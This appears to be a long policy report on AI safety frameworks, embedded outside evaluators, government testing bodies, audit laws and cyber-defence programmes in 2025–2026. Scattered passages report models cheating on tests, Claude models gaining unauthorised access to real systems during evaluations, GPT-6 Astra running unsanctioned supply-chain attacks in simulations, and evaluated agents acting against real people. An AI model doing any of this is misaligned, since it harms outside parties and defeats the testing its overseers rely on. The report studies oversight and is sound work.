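The shortage of long tasks was already visible in December 2025. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR thought was probably noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

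Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of long tasks and a model completed three, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. A model that completed all five could still have a true rate of just under half. METR uses results from the whole set of tasks, which helps, but shorter tasks provide little information about where a very strong model begins to fail.

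The strongest models can also cheat on tests, which makes their ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, an evaluator can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. When there are many such attempts, this choice can change the measured ability a great deal.

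Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, but the available test was reliable only up to 16 hours. The test couldn't show that a model had reached the threshold, so the promise would never take effect if it required proof. If the developer instead had to act whenever it couldn't rule out 40 hours, the promise might take effect at 16 hours, long before the developer thought the safeguards were necessary.

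Whether a developer wants a better test also depends on which of these rules applies. A developer that can wait for proof has little reason to pay for a better test, because the result can only make its obligations start sooner. If it must act under uncertainty, a good test can save it money, since the test might show that the model is still safely below the threshold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken precautions when they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, so they have some reason to want better measurements. But each company still decides how much uncertainty calls for precautions, and a weak test leaves more to its judgment.

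Longer tasks are expensive but affordable. With invented figures, 100 new 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three experts at $150 an hour, would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.8 million, a small part of what METR raised. Time is the harder constraint. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, raising the limit from 16 to 40 hours would keep the test useful for about nine more months, and progress has since been faster. Evaluators therefore have to start building tests well before they need them, when they are least sure that a developer will use the results.

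### When access goes wrong

Testing a model's hacking ability properly often means lowering its safeguards, so a mistake in the test setup can be serious, as with the misconfigured tests at Irregular in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models acted outside the intended boundaries. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test setups and the models' growing ability.

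Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations on July 23. A week later it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. By August 31 it had resumed the evaluations with new safety controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Outside evaluators could therefore have lacked this access for more than five weeks.

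Stopping was a sensible response to tests that had harmed outsiders. But under wording like OpenAI's, a developer that halts outside tests for a good reason also makes them unavailable, so it has no duty to use them in the meantime. A firmer clause would require the developer to hold the model back until testing could resume. The developer would then have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, but also a reason not to halt a questionable test.

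Evaluators also have to spend money protecting the access they get. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted levels its staff learn only what they need. In two notable security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Evaluators inside the company

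Until recently, most outside testers worked from their own offices with the access a developer chose to give them. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers agree to get OpenAI's written approval for any publication and to keep findings on unreleased models confidential unless OpenAI permits disclosure. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

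In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. Altman pledged to match this with "employee-like access" at OpenAI. They made these promises in an essay and a social media post, not in their companies' safety frameworks, so no rule on revising the frameworks applied to them. The promises came soon after the Hugging Face attack, which is more likely to have prompted them than any threshold in the frameworks.

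METR had already tried the arrangement on a small scale. One of its researchers spent three weeks in early 2026 testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. OpenAI staff accompanied the two on site, where they used company devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, but the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

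Anthropic's first named evaluator under the new commitment was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture was a poor first choice, regardless of the quality of its work.

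On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of the AI evaluator METR had company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

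Most outside evaluators don't get these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and in October only METR had the highest. SecureBio was at the lowest level, which covers narrow reviews and requires Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio's tests best fitted a capability threshold, but it was among the evaluators with the least freedom to tell the public what they found.

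OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms, which are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected staff contacts; OpenAI can withhold some information |
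| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

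Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can influence an assessment without changing its conclusions. It can remove confidential evidence that supports a finding, though it can't remove the finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo had not said when its work would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

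Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no established standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. These points are fair for a pilot, but few people would call this employee-like access.

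Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This criticism is more important for judging whether frameworks bind. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. They might find a badly behaved model without establishing whether the company had kept its promise to halt development of such a model.

### Lasting capacity or dependence on access

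Supporters of embedded evaluators can point to how quickly the practice grew. METR went from one researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to a team of six in just over six months. Embedded staff learn how a developer trains its models and where its monitoring is weak, which they could hardly learn from outside. Some of that knowledge will be useful at other companies. METR has also published software for running large numbers of tests, which other evaluators can use even if METR loses its access.

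Six people are still very few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

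Outside evaluators can have too little time, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

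The main objection is that a developer can choose its evaluators and stop working with those it dislikes. An evaluator that has hired people and built secure systems to work inside one company has a lot to lose if the company ends the arrangement, so it may accept worse terms or soften its criticism. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The usual remedies are a long contract or investments that would also be useful to other customers. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks provide little of the protection of a long contract.

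METR's record so far doesn't suggest that it has softened its criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed with the conclusion but wrote that the report did not adequately support it. It also criticised the small sample and question design of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

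METR can be blunt more easily than most evaluators because it takes no money from developers for this work and can test released models without their permission. A commercial evaluator would find it harder. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if Goodfire never intends to sell, the possibility of an acquisition gives a potential buyer another way to influence an evaluator.

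Employees who help evaluators can also face pressure. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the apparent reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration, and he doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. He later called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Whatever the reason, the firings give remaining staff more cause to check with a manager before talking to an evaluator.

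Anthropic's better terms put some pressure on OpenAI, since critics could compare the two companies' arrangements. But either company could still end its programme without breaking its framework. Amodei proposed in November that legislation require embedded evaluators, which could prevent developers from ending these programmes.

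## Government testing bodies and audit requirements

Governments could be steadier backers of AI testing than donors or developers, because they can fund it for years and pass laws that make companies cooperate. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, less than two months after Anthropic published the first safety framework. The timing is weak evidence that the framework prompted them, because Britain had committed the money months earlier.

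### Budgets and powers

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). By February 2024, according to AISI, it had begun testing models before their release, and by May its technical team had more than 30 researchers. Britain also co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments that month, so government influenced developers as well as the other way around.

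The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It recently took a third name, which includes "Super Intelligence" and is abbreviated CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its safety research.

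The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating those models. The work covered the four risks named in the EU's code of practice: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most developers' frameworks leave out manipulation, so the law explains the tender better than any company's threshold does.

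| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or set up | November 2023 | November 2023 | 2024 |
| Known spending | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million for outside evaluation work |
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act |
| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

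CAISI's budget is small even compared with those of private evaluators. Donors pledged $71 million to METR over six months in 2026, which would fund CAISI for about seven years. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so here a developer encouraged the government to invest in testing rather than waiting for it to respond to a promise.

### Which tests match a threshold

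AISI has the broadest record of the three, and some of its work fits developers' frameworks closely:

| AISI's work | Date | Closest part of a framework | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities | May 2024 | The main categories of danger | Loose |
| Template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks | November 2024 | A finding that a model is below a cyber threshold | Close |
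| Experiments on how AI persuades people | December 2025 | None at OpenAI since April 2025 | None |
| Automated method of defeating the best-defended models' safeguards | February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse | Close |
| Simulated cyberattacks with many steps | 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Fairly close |

The clearest case of a matching investment is AISI's work to improve the frameworks themselves. In September 2024 it announced an invitation-only conference to speed up the design and implementation of frameworks. In February 2025 it published papers on how safety cases could help developers carry out the plans in their frameworks. AISI stated the purpose at the time, and the work would have had little point if no developer had written a framework, though a conference and some papers cost much less than years of testing.

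AISI, however, evidently considered persuasion worth studying whether or not OpenAI had promised to act on the results. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but AISI published a large study of it in *Science* that December, and its team on human influence was still publishing in June 2026.

AISI also tests models whose developers have promised very little. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI together tested the cyber ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Governments would want to know what such models can do even if no developer had published a safety framework, because anyone can download them.

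CAISI has helped produce a test that more closely fits OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. The questions concern ordinary procedures that someone could also use to make something harmful. The researchers wanted to know how much a model would help a novice, which the High threshold also depends on. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use.

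The partnership began in February 2025, after the first frameworks were published, so a framework could have influenced it. Scale gave a more general reason, saying it wanted to give the government another way to assess risk, using questions that models had not seen in training. The same concern about novices probably motivated both the test and the thresholds.

### What AISI found in Mythos Preview and Astra

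In spring 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. AISI found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. OpenAI's Critical level covers attacks that a model carries out from start to finish, but only against well-protected targets. Completing a simulation is weaker evidence that a model has reached that level if nobody is defending the simulated network.

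Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks. In June it added 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). No public evidence links either decision to AISI's results.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra focused more on the model's behavior than on its skill. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that the real target relies on. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

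This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September 3 system card, which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be accurate, because OpenAI's largest comparison used ordinary coding tasks, whereas AISI gave the models hacking work, and customers get Astra with its classifiers on. The disagreement still shows why a second tester is useful, since OpenAI's own trap for models that attack surrounding systems had never caught Astra.

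AISI published its findings 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, although OpenAI may have seen them earlier. The findings did not fall under any of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the framework set no rate of unsanctioned attacks at which OpenAI had to delay the release.

No AISI result is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on what it calls "our investigation", and its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were also internal. Anthropic's pause of November 30 was the company's own decision too. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the pause delayed the next frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

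A test can improve a release without delaying it. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and if it finds a way around a safeguard before launch, the developer can fix the weakness. Companies and governments usually keep the details of such attacks private, so AISI may have more influence than the public record shows.

AISI has had trouble containing the models it tests. In July 2026 it found that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 runs. One run involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's runs. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. In October it was still working on its security, an expense it shares with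 private evaluators.

### A tester that cannot block a release

AISI gets models under voluntary agreements, and events in September 2026 showed that these can be fragile. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies had launched three models on September 22. AISI had already said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

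Britain announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Under the conditions in OpenAI's promise of outside testing, the company could leave AISI out and still comply, and more funding for AISI would not have changed that.

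The American government has more power over American companies but hasn't given its testing body a clear role. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the voluntary review of powerful models before release. PPC Land reported that the final order cut the review period from the 90 days proposed in a draft to 30 days after industry objected. Officials settled the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so evaluators who haven't seen it can't design tests to fit its criteria.

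Earlier in 2026 the administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This is a much clearer case of a government changing a release than any of AISI's tests, but the administration relied on executive power, not on a threshold in Anthropic's framework.

OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law would make testing by CAISI mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its own response, and could still be liable for severe harm. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers this approach workable for most risks but weak for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a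 catastrophe.

The proposal also sets a deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI misses it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer may release the model without penalty. In a hypothetical case, CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes three weeks and the deadline is six weeks. If five developers each submit a model at the same time, the teams finish four in time and the fifth developer may release its model untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which would delay the fifth model by three weeks in this example. She also notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget.

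A developer's framework can give such a tester some of the power it lacks. If a company has promised to halt at a threshold and CAISI publishes evidence that its model has crossed it, the company must halt, dispute the evidence or openly break its word. A company that has made no such promise can carry on regardless of the evidence. The tester therefore has less leverage when the developer's promise is vaguer, and less still if the developer alone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI does.

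Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed stronger government powers. Its plan, modelled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. A testing body with that power would not have to rely on a developer's promise, but it would still have to define what counts as failing.

### Audits before auditors

Audit laws give evaluators a stronger reason to add staff than a safety framework does. When developers must by law hire an auditor every year, evaluators can be fairly sure that developers will use their services.

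California's legislature removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes. Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed in spring 2026 and requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for AI developers and their business partners.

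California has since passed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 lets the state approve auditors, called independent verification organisations. A developer that volunteers for an audit can use it as evidence if someone later sues over harm from its AI, but the audit isn't conclusive. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register and to follow rules on independence and reporting.

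Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance. It has, however, set a deadline for hiring the auditors, which arrives well before the rules on who may do the job:

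| Date | What happens | Must developers be audited? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | White House deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors | Not by law |
| May 1, 2027 | California's criteria for approving auditors under SB 813 are due | No |
| 2028 | Annual audits begin in Illinois | Yes |
| 2029 | California's register of auditors under AB 1405 begins | No |

Companies will therefore choose their first auditors before either Californian scheme is ready. Early contracts could give auditors experience but could also establish weak methods that later rules have to accommodate. Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks the government might audit them faster and more independently than a new private industry paid by the companies it audits.

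An audit of compliance also creates little demand for new tests of what models can do, because the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework. If the framework calls for suitable evaluations, the auditor does not need to develop better ones to confirm that the company ran some. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness. A precise framework gives an auditor more to check, which is another reason for a developer to prefer a vague one.

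### The proposals of November 2026

On November 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems. His plan would also set minimum safety standards, require outside oversight and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The cap would limit how much computing power a company could use to have AI do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. None of this is law, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan from January.

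In Washington, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act the next day. It would set a federal minimum and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two rival bills followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

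| Bill | Who tests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before every release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government sets the standards and can limit the pace of development |

These bills would turn publicly funded testing from a voluntary service into a condition of sale. Most of SAFE's measures, however, would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, while CAISI was still building the capacity to advise on using that power.

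### Whether frameworks hold regulation back

Lawmakers first used frameworks as a model for legislation, most directly in SB 53. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes a few jurisdictions turning voluntary practices into legal requirements.

The later proposals imply that self-written rules are not enough, since California and the SAFE bill would have the government set minimum standards. But when Newsom spoke of strengthening a "nation-leading framework", he meant the state's laws, not any company's policy. Critics outside government argue more openly that self-regulation has failed. In November a group of researchers and commentators signed a statement accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while lobbying for rules that suited it. Anthropic announced its February revision, however, so "quietly" is an unfair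 description of that change.

Sceptics also argue that frameworks delay regulation by making it look unnecessary. The White House's record gives this argument some support. The administration has favoured voluntary safeguards throughout, and Trump asked the companies that signed the accord for "tremendous self-policing". An administration that wants to avoid binding rules can defend that position more easily when companies already have their own policies.

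The companies rarely say their frameworks make laws unnecessary. In 2023, the year it published its first framework, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its June 2026 proposal says the world "needs more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first move toward such legislation. The companies gave up little by making these statements, and OpenAI's proposal would replace state laws while leaving release decisions to the developer. But the statements make it harder for either company to argue later that voluntary promises are enough.

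Direct lobbying is a simpler explanation for much of the delay. Opponents of regulation spent a year disrupting executive orders, trying to override state laws and stalling in Congress, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Pressure for new rules grew after AI agents attacked real systems in 2026. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that November said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Company frameworks had been public for three years by then and had not prevented the attacks or the pressure for new rules.

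Frameworks may have had more influence on what the laws require. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Existing frameworks gave lawmakers a milder alternative that companies could accept, though Newsom might have vetoed a second strict bill even without them. Frameworks did not keep audits out of legislation for long, since Illinois passed an audit requirement within a year of SB 53, but no state law will require an audit before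 2028.

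## Cyber defenders, business customers and insurers

Banks, software companies and water utilities have a strong reason to prepare for AI models that can hack, because they would suffer the attacks. Two announcements in 2026 help show what prompts them to spend. In April, Anthropic restricted a model with exceptional hacking ability, although its safety framework did not require this. In August, OpenAI warned that its next model might have crossed the Critical threshold in its framework. If thresholds prompt spending that capability alone does not, defenders should have taken steps after OpenAI's warning that they were not already taking after Anthropic's announcement.

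### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

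Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. On one test of cyber ability cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

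Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it imposed the restriction because of this large increase in capability, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to. The year's first big warning to defenders therefore came from Anthropic's judgment about one model.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of these figures yet, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

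Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published how far it had got with the serious flaws:

| Flaws of high or critical severity in open-source code | Number by May 22 |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
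| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some bugs that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them.)

Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By then there were too few people to fix the flaws being found. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The credits can pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them, since many partners use the model to write patches, but someone still has to check and release each patch.

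In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Any money they spent on meeting these requirements was a response to a developer's condition, but the condition applied only to using one model and was set outside Anthropic's safety framework.

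### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders access to models that refuse fewer security tasks. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more sensitive jobs such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes one of the Red models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find zero-days and chain them into attacks.

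OpenAI expanded the programme on August 10, three days after it warned that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists sixteen partners, including Accenture, IBM, PwC, CrowdStrike and Cisco, which use the models in their own products and services. Companies of this size rarely agree terms in three days, so the warning probably wasn't why they joined.

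OpenAI made the larger commitment on September 3, the day it began releasing Astra. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The money is for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. OpenAI said 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak. It had also offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help after attacks on American water systems.

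Astra's Critical rating helps explain why defenders would want to join Daybreak Blue, through which OpenAI planned to widen access to the cyber abilities it had withheld from ordinary customers. A security team that wanted the best tool now had to apply and accept OpenAI's conditions. The threshold therefore affected outsiders, but Anthropic had created the same incentive in April without a threshold.

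### Whose money it was

Most of the published sums came from the developers:

| Contribution | Who bears the cost | Stated amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Up to $100 million |
| Donations to open-source groups | Anthropic | $4 million |
| Subsidised Daybreak access, training and support | OpenAI | $1 billion |
| Checking and fixing flaws in partners' own software | Partners | None |
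| New security investment at UBS and Goldman Sachs | The banks | None |
| Open tools and models for the alliance formed in July | Its members | None |

The first and third amounts look larger than they are because each developer values its credits at its own prices. Once its credits ran out, a Glasswing partner would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. A hypothetical scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, so $100 million would pay for about 26,700 such scans. If running the model cost Anthropic half of what it charged, the $100 million in credits would cost it $50 million. Free credits also win customers, who may keep paying once they have built their security work around a model.

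An investment counts as matching only if outsiders spend their own money. Partners certainly spent staff time, since they had hundreds of serious flaws per company to fix, but they haven't published what it cost. Banks were just as vague about their spending. The chief executive of UBS said on an April 29 earnings call that the issue would require "a lot of investments and resources", S&P Global reported. Trium Cyber's *Myth or Modern Threat?* describes Goldman Sachs, which had access to Mythos, as accelerating its investment. JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank already spent heavily on security and that AI had made the job harder, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

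All three banks were talking about Mythos, and they spoke more than three months before OpenAI's warning. The partners are also a poor sample for measuring how access affects spending, because Anthropic picked organisations such as Apple and JPMorganChase that would have had large security teams anyway.

### An alliance formed after an incident

On July 27, days after news of the Hugging Face attack, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open security tools. Morris (2026) reported that the founding members included Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them.

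NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the attack as a reason for the project. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

No threshold can have prompted the alliance, since OpenAI's first warning about Astra came eleven days later. But the safeguards that frameworks require, such as refusals, may have contributed unintentionally. If refusals also block defenders in an emergency, some defenders will invest in models without such limits. Daybreak and Anthropic's similar programme for vetted security professionals reduce the problem, but only for teams approved before an attack starts.

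It is unclear how much new spending the alliance involved. NVIDIA contributed models, data and a new research framework for AI agents, but several other contributions already existed, such as Hugging Face's file format for storing model weights safely. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in open models, because companies that run their own models need chips. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* argues that a voluntary alliance is no substitute for government rules.

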